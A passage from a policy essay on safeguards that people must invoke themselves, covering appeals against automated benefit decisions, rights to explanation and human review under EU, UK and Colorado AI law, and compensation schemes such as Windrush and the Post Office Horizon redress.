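In the Netherlands, many parents did appeal, and the courts ruled against them. The state pays childcare benefit in advance and expects parents to cover part of the cost. The tax authority checked afterwards, and if a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, it treated her as entitled to no benefit for that year. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and a parent had receipts for only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She would have to repay the full €10,000, although only €500 was in doubt.

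Software mattered less here than in the other two cases. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for using nationality as a risk factor and reported that staff were not told why it had flagged an application. The model discriminated in whom it flagged, but the all-or-nothing rule turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt, and that rule would have done the same to a parent picked at random.

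For years the country's highest court for such cases, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required full repayment regardless of hardship. Lower courts mostly followed it. Judges often worked from incomplete files because the tax authority had not handed over all the documents. On 23 October 2019 the division changed its interpretation and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the law, so the division's judges could have adopted this interpretation earlier. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the division acknowledged that it had kept its strict interpretation for too long.

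The courts had some excuse, since parliament had written a harsh law and pressed for strict action against fraud. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, blamed the legislature, the government and the judges. By the time the courts changed course, a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament, several journalists and a critical report by the National Ombudsman had exposed the affair. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

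Parents lost their appeals because the judges applied the same rule as the tax authority. A low reversal rate would therefore have been evidence only that officials had followed the rule, not that the rule was fair or even required by law.

### Whether cheaper appeals would have been enough

Cheaper appeals alone would have helped the Dutch parents least. When the chance of winning, *p*, is close to zero, even a free appeal is not worth the effort, and more appeals would mostly have led to more rulings against parents. Many more hardship cases might have made the judges reconsider sooner, but for years the cases they did see did not change their position.

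In Michigan, appeals worked well for the people who made them, so more appeals would have helped. But people often failed to appeal because they didn't know about the decision rather than because of the cost, and even a free appeal is useless to someone who learns of the decision after the deadline. Proper notice would have helped more, as would a rule against treating silence as proof of fraud, which would have protected people even if they did nothing.

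Appealing a Robodebt decision to Australia's tribunal was already free, but people still had to find old payslips. If ten times as many had appealed, the share appealing would still have been only about 3 per cent, and the department could have gone on losing in private. If half had appealed, the tribunal could not have coped and the scheme would probably have collapsed. Legal aid paid for the two court cases that ended Robodebt. They worked because a Federal Court judgment against averaging would have been public and impossible to confine to one recipient. Subsidising one such case can therefore do more than making thousands of private appeals slightly easier.

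Australia responded by making tribunal rulings harder to ignore. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant, and can compel a department to attend. The president can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally take into account in similar cases. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou is confident that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That may be right, but the president first has to notice the pattern, and Kyrou concedes that a department could still settle a case to avoid the panel's ruling. The president could then refer the problem to an advisory council, which can investigate without a willing claimant.

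The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also recommended that the government not collect a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. This would make it easier to challenge a debt, but it would not help the 60 per cent who never engaged with the department or gave up.

None of these systems was a modern language model, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could check by hand. But the lesson about appeals applies to any agency that uses one system for hundreds of thousands of decisions, because each appeal corrects one result and leaves the system running. A language model's errors could be harder to spot. Carney could identify income averaging as the flaw and reject it in general terms, but a model might interpret one claimant's letter correctly and another's incorrectly, with no stated rule for a tribunal to reject.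 The agency might also replace the model before the appeal ended and argue that the ruling no longer applied. A review of unappealed decisions, like the one in Michigan, would still work because it requires only the case files and someone to decide them again.

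## Rights to explanation, complaint and human review in AI law

Several legislatures have created rights for people assessed by software. Depending on the law, someone who loses a job, loan or benefit because of such an assessment can ask for an explanation, have a person review the case, or complain to a regulator. Almost all of these rights are invoked safeguards, which apply only when someone uses them, and using them often requires knowledge that only the decision-maker has. The table compares five of these rights as they stood in December 2026.

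| Right | Who can use it | What she must know first | What she files | What she can get | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant decision that software made alone | That no human made it | A request to the organization | Human review and a chance to contest | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone significantly harmed, in her own view, by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | That the organization used such a system | A request to the organization | An explanation | Formally, but probably unusable before December 2027 |
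| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | What the breach was and which regulator is responsible | A complaint to that regulator | No ruling on her own case | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | That no human was meaningfully involved | A request or objection to the organization | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Yes |
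| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Anyone refused or disadvantaged in a decision that software materially influenced | Little, because the organization must tell her | A request to the organization | A way to correct data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | No, duties start in January 2027 |

### Automated decisions and credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

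In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. But the exceptions cover a lot of ordinary business, and when one of them applies, the person gets human review only by asking for it.

The word "solely" in Article 22 is a further obstacle because an organization can reply that a human made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender turned down an applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA gave only general information about its method and argued that the lender had made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, the applicant could have learned little from either company, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

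*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what such a person is entitled to learn. An algorithm had rated a woman as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the result, partly citing trade secrecy. According to BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, the Court required a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, with enough detail for her to use her other rights. A complex formula would not be enough. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

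Both claimants had to go through a regulator and a national court before their cases reached the EU's highest court. There they won a ruling on their right to information, but not the loan or the phone. Few people would go to that trouble just for their own benefit, even though the precedent helps everyone who comes later.

Court rulings are poor evidence of how often people use Article 22 of the GDPR, because no court rules on a request for human review that the lender grants. Counts of requests and of decisions changed after review would be more informative. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish such counts for content moderation, but Article 22 places no similar duty on lenders or employers.

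### Whether Article 86 is usable yet

Article 86 of the AI Act could help many people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It applies when an organization bases a decision that significantly affects a person on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human made the final choice. The system must be on the Act's Annex III list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If another EU law already gives that person the same right, they must use that law instead.

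Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation but does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. BEUC wants EU guidelines to encourage organizations to explain decisions without being asked, and to require those that refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short deadline.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, did not directly postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment left unchanged have applied since 2 August 2026.

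In practice, though, the delay very probably affects Article 86 as well. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so until December 2027 an employer can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The delay also covers organizations' duty to tell people that they are using such a system on them, and without that notice a rejected applicant may not know there is anything to ask about.

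The third and strongest reason is that, under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system in use in December 2026 predates those rules. A job applicant rejected by recruitment software today therefore appears to have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

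This exemption could continue after the delay ends. A bank that starts using a new credit-scoring system in November 2027 might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 unless the system's design changes significantly. That gives suppliers a reason to describe their updates as minor. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

A court could disagree. It might reason that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have listed it, and that a system on the Annex III list needs no further classification. That would answer the first argument but not the one from Article 111. The European Commission's public guidance is also inconsistent about the date. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives December 2027 as the start of the Annex III duties but still exempts only systems on the market before August 2026.

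### Complaints to the AI Office

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, even if the breach did not affect them. The regulator must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision on their own case.

For now, people also have fewer grounds for complaint under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists what regulators began to enforce in August 2026, including the bans on especially harmful systems and the rule that chatbots must tell users they are not human. People will have to wait until the high-risk rules apply to complain that recruitment software lacks human oversight.

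The Commission's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, has an online form for complaints about two kinds of system: those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large platforms or search engines. National regulators deal with the rest. Suppose a chatbot fails to disclose that it is a machine. The complaint goes to the AI Office if the company offering the chatbot also developed the model, but to a national regulator if a bank built the chatbot on another company's model. Most customers don't know whose model they are talking to, so they may not know where to complain.

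According to the trade publication PPC Land, the form lists fewer exceptions to the Office's powers than the Regulation does, so even a careful reader could misjudge which complaints the Office can handle. The Office reduces this problem by telling people when a complaint falls outside its remit. With the complainant's consent, it can also refer the complaint to a national regulator or to an authority that protects fundamental rights.

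Complainants must name the country, describe the alleged breach in detail, and give their identity and contact details. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* says the Office needs these details to assess and handle the complaint, which it treats as confidential. Only whistleblowers with a professional connection to the companies involved can use the anonymous channel. A shop that depends on a platform's AI-driven advertising and fears losing its account would have to complain under its own name or find someone else to do it. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* notes that public interest organizations can also use the form, so a trade association might be able to complain instead.

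### Complaining about a supplier

Downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build products on someone else's AI model, seem unable to use that workaround. They have a separate channel for complaints about the model's developer, and under the Act only they have the right to use it. The channel covers the developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55, such as supplying technical documentation, having a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, assessing serious risks.

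According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a downstream provider must email a signed form that explains why it qualifies, gives reasons for the complaint and contains enough information for the Commission to assess it. The provider cannot complain anonymously. PPC Land, citing the channel's privacy statement, reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the parties a complaint concerns can get access to the file to defend themselves.

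This access is reasonable, because a developer facing a fine of millions of euros should be able to see the evidence against it. But it makes the promise of confidentiality much less useful to the complainant, which mainly needs protection from the developer. For example, a start-up that sells a contract-checking tool and relies on one supplier's model might get better documentation from a successful complaint. If the supplier responded by raising prices or ending the contract, the start-up could lose its whole product. In the earlier formula, *B* is modest, and *L*, the loss if things go badly, could be the entire business. The start-up could suffer this loss even if its complaint succeeds, because a supplier may resent a justified complaint.

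A start-up that can switch models within a week has much less to fear. The channel will therefore probably work better for companies with several suppliers, or for large customers the developer wants to keep, than for companies that depend on a single developer.

### Britain's change from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after leaving the Union but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act generally allows organizations to let software make significant decisions alone, provided they have safeguards. Organizations must inform people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

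Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework. It reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Parliament thus removed a safeguard that applied automatically and kept those that people must invoke. The practical loss may be small, because the old ban had wide exceptions and its effect depended on enforcement. But a company that once needed a legal ground before automating a decision can now automate it first and wait for people to object.

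The new Act could help the cleaner with the housing benefit if the council cut her payment without meaningful human involvement. The council would have to give her information about the decision, and she would see the mistake if that information mentioned the second wage. But the Act does not specify that level of detail. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, and can also define meaningful human involvement. If their definition covered an official who approves hundreds of the software's results a day, the safeguards would no longer apply to her case, and she could not easily find out how long the official had spent on it.

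### Colorado's automatic notice

Colorado has gone further in addressing cases where people don't know they have something to contest. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies whenever software materially influences the outcome, so an organization can't avoid it by having a human sign off on the result.

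An organization must tell people in advance that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organization must send her, within 30 days and without being asked, a plain description of the software's role, instructions for finding out what kinds of data it used, and an explanation of her rights.

She does have to ask for the review itself. The reviewer must have the authority and training to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. But the organization owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the right could weaken as more people use it. If an employer rejects 20,000 applicants and 1 per cent ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take 100 hours of staff time. If 20 per cent ask, they take 2,000 hours, and the employer has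 a much better argument that they are not commercially reasonable.

The Act lets people correct wrong facts about themselves, but not predictions or scores. It also exempts fraud-prevention technologies, so it might not cover a system like Michigan's, which falsely accused unemployed people of fraud.

Someone who is wrongly refused a review can't sue under the Act. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must first give an organization 60 days to fix any fixable violation (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A company could ignore requests until the attorney general sends notice, then comply without a penalty. Unless the attorney general pursues many such cases, *K*, the cost of being caught, will be low.

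Colorado also dropped some automatic safeguards before they took effect. Its 2024 law would have required employers to have risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, removes many of these duties and concentrates on notice, records and human review. Its duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay them.

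### Errors that only show up in groups

Assessing the software as a whole can reveal errors that no explanation to one person would. Suppose recruitment software accepts 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of equally qualified women. Of every 80 women it rejects, 70 would also have been rejected at the men's rate, and the other ten would have been accepted. A rejected woman's own file may not show which group she is in, and the employer might truthfully tell each of these women that she had a gap in her work history. Someone would need the results of roughly 300 men and 300 women to have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically.

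This is a serious objection to relying on individual rights. Kaminski, a law professor whom BEUC quotes, notes that what people need to see depends on the right they want to use. They need access to the data to correct an error, but they need to know the factors behind the decision to claim discrimination. In the recruitment example, the rejected woman would also need other applicants' results, which none of the five rights gives her.

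New York City's Local Law 144 takes the other approach, with an automatic safeguard in the form of a bias audit. Langley (2026) reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tools.

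Early compliance looked poor. In 2024, Wright and colleagues reported that very few of the employers they checked had posted an audit or a notice. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell whether a missing notice meant a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These violations were unproven, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain.

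The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and that applicants often did not know AI was being used. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department also handled complaints badly and did little checking of its own. An applicant who doesn't know that software screened her can't complain that the employer failed to tell her, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss the employers who disclose least. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

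In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the best-known case for individual rights, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system. They base this right on due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing before an authority takes something from them. They distinguish laws that set out a precise procedure from those that state only a general standard, and laws that offer only a procedure from those that also establish a substantive right. Colorado's 30-day notice is a precise procedure, while the British safeguards are closer to a general standard.

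Their argument is convincing but incomplete, because audits have the opposite weakness. A bias audit of the council's software might find that it treats men and women equally and still miss that it has credited one cleaner with another woman's wages. The cleaner is much better placed to spot that mistake, provided somebody shows her the data. But a hearing also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Although a person can prove that she did not earn a second wage, she would struggle to prove that a prediction of how well she would do a job was wrong.

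Individual complaints can expose a wider problem if someone collects and compares them, which nobody did with the tribunal rulings against Robodebt. According to A&O Shearman, European consumer organizations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act since 27 July 2026. An organization that suspected a credit-scoring system of bias could sue on behalf of thousands of people. It would still need the system's records, and the Act's record-keeping rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

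## Compensation schemes and who claims from them

A collective action over a biased credit-scoring system might end in a settlement worth millions, and a public scandal can push a government to set up a fund. The money then has to reach thousands of people who took no part in the case. Most redress schemes distribute it in six steps.

1. *Eligibility*: the organizers decide whose losses count.
2. *Notice*: they tell those people about the scheme.
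3. *Proof*: the claimant shows who she is and what she lost.
4. *Valuation*: an assessor puts a figure on the loss.
5. *Offer*: the claimant accepts the figure or challenges it.
6. *Payment*: the money arrives.

Suppose a gym chain has overcharged its members by £40 each. If it has their payment records and bank details, it can refund them without their having to claim, including those who never noticed the mistake. If it has lost the records, members have to come forward with old bank statements, and the refund becomes a safeguard they have to invoke.

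### How many people claim

The best figures on claim rates come from *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. The FTC ordered seven companies that administer class action settlements to supply data on large cases, mostly from 2013 to 2015. Of the 149 settlements in its sample, 124 required at least some people to file a claim. In the median settlement, 9 per cent of those who received a notice claimed. Across everyone notified, the rate was 4 per cent, so the largest settlements tended to have lower claim rates. Administrators approved 86 per cent of claims, and people cashed 77 per cent of the cheques, so fewer than 30 of every 1,000 people notified received any money.

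The FTC also pays refunds from its own cases. It posts cheques when it has a reliable customer list, and 67 per cent of recipients cash them. Otherwise it asks people to apply, and 5 to 20 per cent do. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agency asks for applications only where its records are poor. But the class action administrators had a postal or email address for everyone they notified directly, so missing contact details can't explain most of the gap.

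Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) concludes that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible. This is sound advice when a company knows its customers, but a cereal manufacturer has no list of the people who buy its boxes in supermarkets. Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies, found that class members received on average only 23 per cent of the money in settlements that required claims. The rest went on lawyers' fees, expenses and payments to third parties such as charities. The firm uses this finding to criticise class actions, but it equally supports paying people without requiring a claim.

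The format of the notice seems to affect how many people claim. About 10 per cent of people claimed when administrators posted them a full packet with a form, compared with 6 per cent for postcards and 3 per cent for emails. Postcards with a detachable claim form had about the same claim rate as packets. The FTC did not assign formats at random, so something other than format may explain some of the difference. For example, a company that has its customers' postal addresses may also have a closer relationship with them.

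Other results are harder to explain if people simply weigh the effort and risk of claiming against the payment. People were no more likely to claim when the typical payment was larger, and the FTC found no significant link between claim rates and the length of the form or the documents required. Bloomberg Law's *Surprising Results From FTC Study of Class Settlement Claims Response Rates* reports that requiring claimants to swear under penalty of perjury made no significant difference either.

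The most likely explanation is that most people never get as far as the form, so they never weigh the payment against the paperwork. In a separate online experiment, the FTC showed people settlement emails in a mock inbox, and only 38 per cent understood what they were. Putting the refund amount in the subject line made people less likely to say they would open the email, presumably because it looked like a scam.

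### The platform that traders could ignore

The EU's online dispute platform let shoppers with a complaint about an online purchase ask the trader to accept an out-of-court dispute body. Every online trader had to link to the platform. According to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the platform, it had two to three million visitors a year. Only a minority complained, and traders agreed to take part in 2 per cent of those complaints, or about 200 cases a year. These figures imply about 10,000 complaints a year, or one for every 200 to 300 visitors.

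The platform stopped accepting complaints in March 2025 and closed that July. EU legislators considered it too little used to justify its cost, but traders also blocked 98 per cent of cases by declining or not replying. At that rate, even ten times as many complaints would have led to only about 2,000 cases a year going forward. Some traders may have settled directly with shoppers after receiving a complaint, and the 200 cases a year that went forward would not include those settlements.

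### Windrush

Members of the Windrush generation came to Britain lawfully between 1948 and 1973, mainly from the Caribbean. After 2012 some of them lost jobs, homes or medical care because they could not prove their immigration status. The Home Office, whose policies had caused the harm, opened a compensation scheme in April 2019 and still runs it.

Claims fell from about 200 a month to fewer than 50 during the first year, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026). The Home Office found that many people had not heard of the scheme or did not trust it. Some feared that claiming would bring immigration officers to their door, and others thought the awards were too small to justify the effort. An advertising campaign made little difference.

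Claims rose substantially only after December 2020, when the Home Office raised the maximum award for the effect on a person's life from £10,000 to £100,000. It also began paying £10,000 as soon as a claimant had shown some harm. Two months earlier it had relaxed the standard of proof, which for some losses had been "beyond reasonable doubt", the test for a criminal conviction. Claimants therefore had more to gain and a better chance of getting it, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

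By January 2026 the Windrush compensation scheme had received 11,475 claims, between 79 and 100 per cent of the number the Home Office expected over the scheme's lifetime. Only 3,148 of the 9,224 closed claims had led to a payment. Another 5,203 ended in a "nil award", meaning the claimant met the eligibility rules but was entitled to nothing. The Home Office says that many of these claimants had suffered no financial loss, or had suffered things the scheme doesn't cover, such as racism when they arrived. The Windrush Commissioner, who independently oversees the government's response, plans to review a sample of nil awards. If the sample is random and includes people who never complained, the review could show how many nil awards were wrong.

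Claimants asked for a first review in 28 per cent of cases, whereas patients appealed only 0.3 per cent of marketplace insurance denials. People who had already recognised the harm, blamed the Home Office and filled in a long form were evidently willing to challenge the result as well. Since January 2026, claimants have been able to receive up to three-quarters of their expected award during a review (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), so they no longer have to choose between contesting an offer and having money to live on.

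The scheme pays up to £1,500 towards obtaining probate when someone claims for a relative who has died, but it covers no other legal costs. The Home Office says people can claim without a lawyer. One group representing claimants told the National Audit Office that officials had rejected some claims and then paid them when solicitors submitted the same cases. This is only an anecdote, but unlike most evidence about legal help, it compares the same claims with and without a lawyer.

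### Fixed sums and letters in the Horizon schemes

Sub-postmasters whom the Post Office wrongly blamed for shortfalls can claim from different schemes, depending on whether a court convicted them and whether they were among the 555 who sued. The table compares the three main Horizon schemes with the Windrush scheme and a scheme for veterans harmed by the armed forces' ban on homosexuality. The figures for Horizon claims received and settled come from *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The rest of the table, including the expected numbers and fixed sums for Horizon, comes from the National Audit Office's report, whose claim counts run to January 2026.

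| Scheme | Claims expected | Claims received | Paid or settled | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, not convicted and did not sue | About 14,000 | 14,609 | 12,260 | £75,000 |
| Horizon, sued but not convicted | 492 | 486 | 457 | £75,000 |
| Horizon, convicted | About 740 | 535 | 505 | £600,000 |
| LGBT veterans | 2,500–2,900 | 2,113 | 996 | £50,000 if dismissed |
| Windrush | 11,500–14,500 | 11,475 | 3,148 | None |

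The first Horizon scheme opened in 2020 and drew 2,417 claims by its original deadline. Claimants had to show what they had lost, in some cases 20 years earlier. In March 2024 the government added a fixed offer of £75,000, for which they had to prove only their identity and eligibility. By the end of October the total had reached only 4,267. Between October and December the Post Office wrote to 19,700 potential claimants about the offer, and claims began to rise steeply. More than 10,000 further claims arrived before the scheme closed in January 2026.

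The offer was simple, but few people knew about it, and it had little effect for seven months. The letters might also have had little effect if they had asked people to reconstruct their accounts from 2004. Later letters and the approaching deadline contributed to the surge too, but it was still far larger than any increase an advertising campaign achieved for Windrush.

Fixed-sum claims are paid much faster than fully assessed ones. In the scheme for those who sued, the government took an average of 24 working days to pay a fixed-sum claim once it was complete, and 147 days to pay a fully assessed one. Counting from registration, the averages were 224 and 521 days, so most of the delay came before the claim was complete and the official count began. The scheme recorded only 51 full claims in its first ten months, partly because officials had underestimated how long it would take to get information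 about losses from the Post Office.

A fixed sum is faster than a full assessment but less accurate. Fully assessed claims in that scheme averaged £724,262, nearly ten times the fixed sum of £75,000. People with large losses had the most reason to ask for a full assessment, so the typical person who took the fixed sum gave up far less than the difference of about £650,000. But some must have accepted less than they were owed because they were old, ill or tired of the dispute. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 27 February 2026* (2026) records 1,276 people who applied for full assessment in the first scheme and then switched to the fixed sum. They may have realized that their losses were below £75,000, or they may have run out of patience.

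The government pays for lawyers throughout the claims of sub-postmasters who sued. By January 2026, 43 per cent of those whose claims had concluded had first challenged an offer. In the scheme for those who did not sue, a claimant gets £1,200 for advice, and only after receiving a fully assessed offer. Claimants' groups told the National Audit Office that some successful challenges there had produced ten times the original offer. An appeals process opened in April 2025, but by July 2026 it had only 120 complete cases and had settled 26. The group that sued was already organized and probably had larger losses, so legal help can't be the only reason it challenged offers more often.

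If it goes ahead, Britain's motor finance scheme will test direct contact on a much larger scale. The FCA (2026), the financial regulator, wants lenders to compensate customers who were not told about commission on their car loans. Lenders must find and contact those who are owed money, but customers who haven't complained must reply within six months to join. The regulator expects 75 per cent of eligible customers to take part, which would leave about £2.5 billion unclaimed. Results may be a long way off, because a tribunal will hear challenges to the scheme from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders need not pay until the hearing ends (Wraight, 2026).

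### Suing a software maker in the EU

No comparable scheme exists for people harmed by AI, so they have to claim from the company responsible. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for some of them. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless.

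In AI cases, the evidence a claimant needs is usually on the maker's servers. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The Directive also specifies when courts must presume facts that are hard for her to prove.

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
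- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- It can presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, provided that the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

Under the Directive, the company can rebut any of these presumptions, but if it withholds its records, it risks having the court decide the point against it. By contrast, a sub-postmaster accused on the basis of Horizon data had to find evidence of a fault before the court would question the computer's reliability.

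The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the claimant doesn't use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. People therefore can't claim compensation under it when an AI assistant books them a non-refundable flight for the wrong month, or when recruitment software wrongly rejects their application. Most decisions that people contest under the laws in the previous section are of this kind.

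The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made some claims over harm caused by AI easier to bring. It covered fault-based claims for any type of loss that national law compensates. If a company refused a victim's request for evidence about a high-risk AI system, a court could have ordered disclosure, even before a lawsuit. If the victim then proved that the company had breached a relevant duty, the court could often have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour. The victim would still have had to go to court and prove the breach.

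### A deleted photograph collection

Suppose a retired teacher asks the AI assistant in a photo app released in 2027 to remove duplicates, and it deletes 9,000 family photographs. A data-recovery firm charges her €600 to restore them.

She is eligible, because the new Directive covers the cost of restoring private data. The old Directive would have been little help, since it excluded the first €500 of property damage and lawyers disputed whether software was a product. But nobody has to tell her that she has a claim. She gave the instruction herself, so she may well conclude, like the cleaner, that the mistake was hers, and most such claims would probably never be made.

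Suppose instead that she suspects the app. The company replies that she approved the deletion and offers her a free month's subscription. The company holds the log that would settle the matter, and a court can order its release only if she sues. A technician's report and her own time would cost her €450, which she could not recover, and if she lost she would also owe €200 of the company's costs. By the earlier formula, suing is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is at least 81 per cent. Without the presumptions her chance might be 50 per cent, and she would lose €250 on average by suing. If the presumptions raised her chance to 90 per cent, she would gain €70 on average.

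That improves her legal position, but hardly anyone would go to court for €70. If the same fault had affected 10,000 users, they would have lost €6 million in total, and the company could probably identify all of them from its logs. A consumer organization might sue on their behalf, which the Directive allows where EU or national law permits it, but it would first have to discover that the deletions had a common cause.

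### Ombudsmen, insurance and funds

An ombudsman would make the teacher's claim much cheaper. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, suggested in 2023 that the government explore creating one for AI. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is an obvious model. A customer complains to the firm first, then can take the dispute to the ombudsman free of charge, and the decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A company could not end the case by ignoring it, as traders did on the EU platform. The teacher would spend a few hours instead of €450. She would still have to start the process herself, so the service would not help users who blamed themselves and never complained.

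Compulsory insurance requires the company to act first, by buying cover. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider requiring it for some kinds of robot, as for cars, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. In 2020 a Parliament resolution drafted by the German member Axel Voss called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and pay for harm regardless of fault. A photo app would probably not count as high-risk. Insurance can pay a judgment that a bankrupt start-up can't, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before selling a policy. But the victim still has to notice the harm and claim against an insurer that handles such claims every day.

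In a 2024 paper, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance with a different aim, to help deter catastrophes. He argued that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should award punitive damages that also reflect the possible disaster. This would greatly increase what a victim could win and what an error could cost the company. It would also make the deterrent depend on somebody with a small loss deciding to sue, although the prospect of a large award would attract lawyers to cases they now turn down.

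The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has recommended a permanent organization to design and run compensation schemes for people harmed by public bodies, including by errors in their software. The National Audit Office had made a similar recommendation in 2024, and ministers planned to respond by summer 2026. The new body's value to victims would depend largely on whether it could open a scheme on its own initiative and search a department's files for everyone affected. If it could only administer schemes that ministers had already agreed to, victims would first need a scandal, or a lawsuit like the one the 555 sub-postmasters brought, to get ministers to agree to one.

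## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

Fujitsu's staff could read the Horizon error records that the sub-postmasters did not have. People inside an organization often learn of a danger before anyone outside, sometimes early enough to prevent the harm. An employee who reports what she knows bears the burden of using an invoked safeguard that mainly protects other people.

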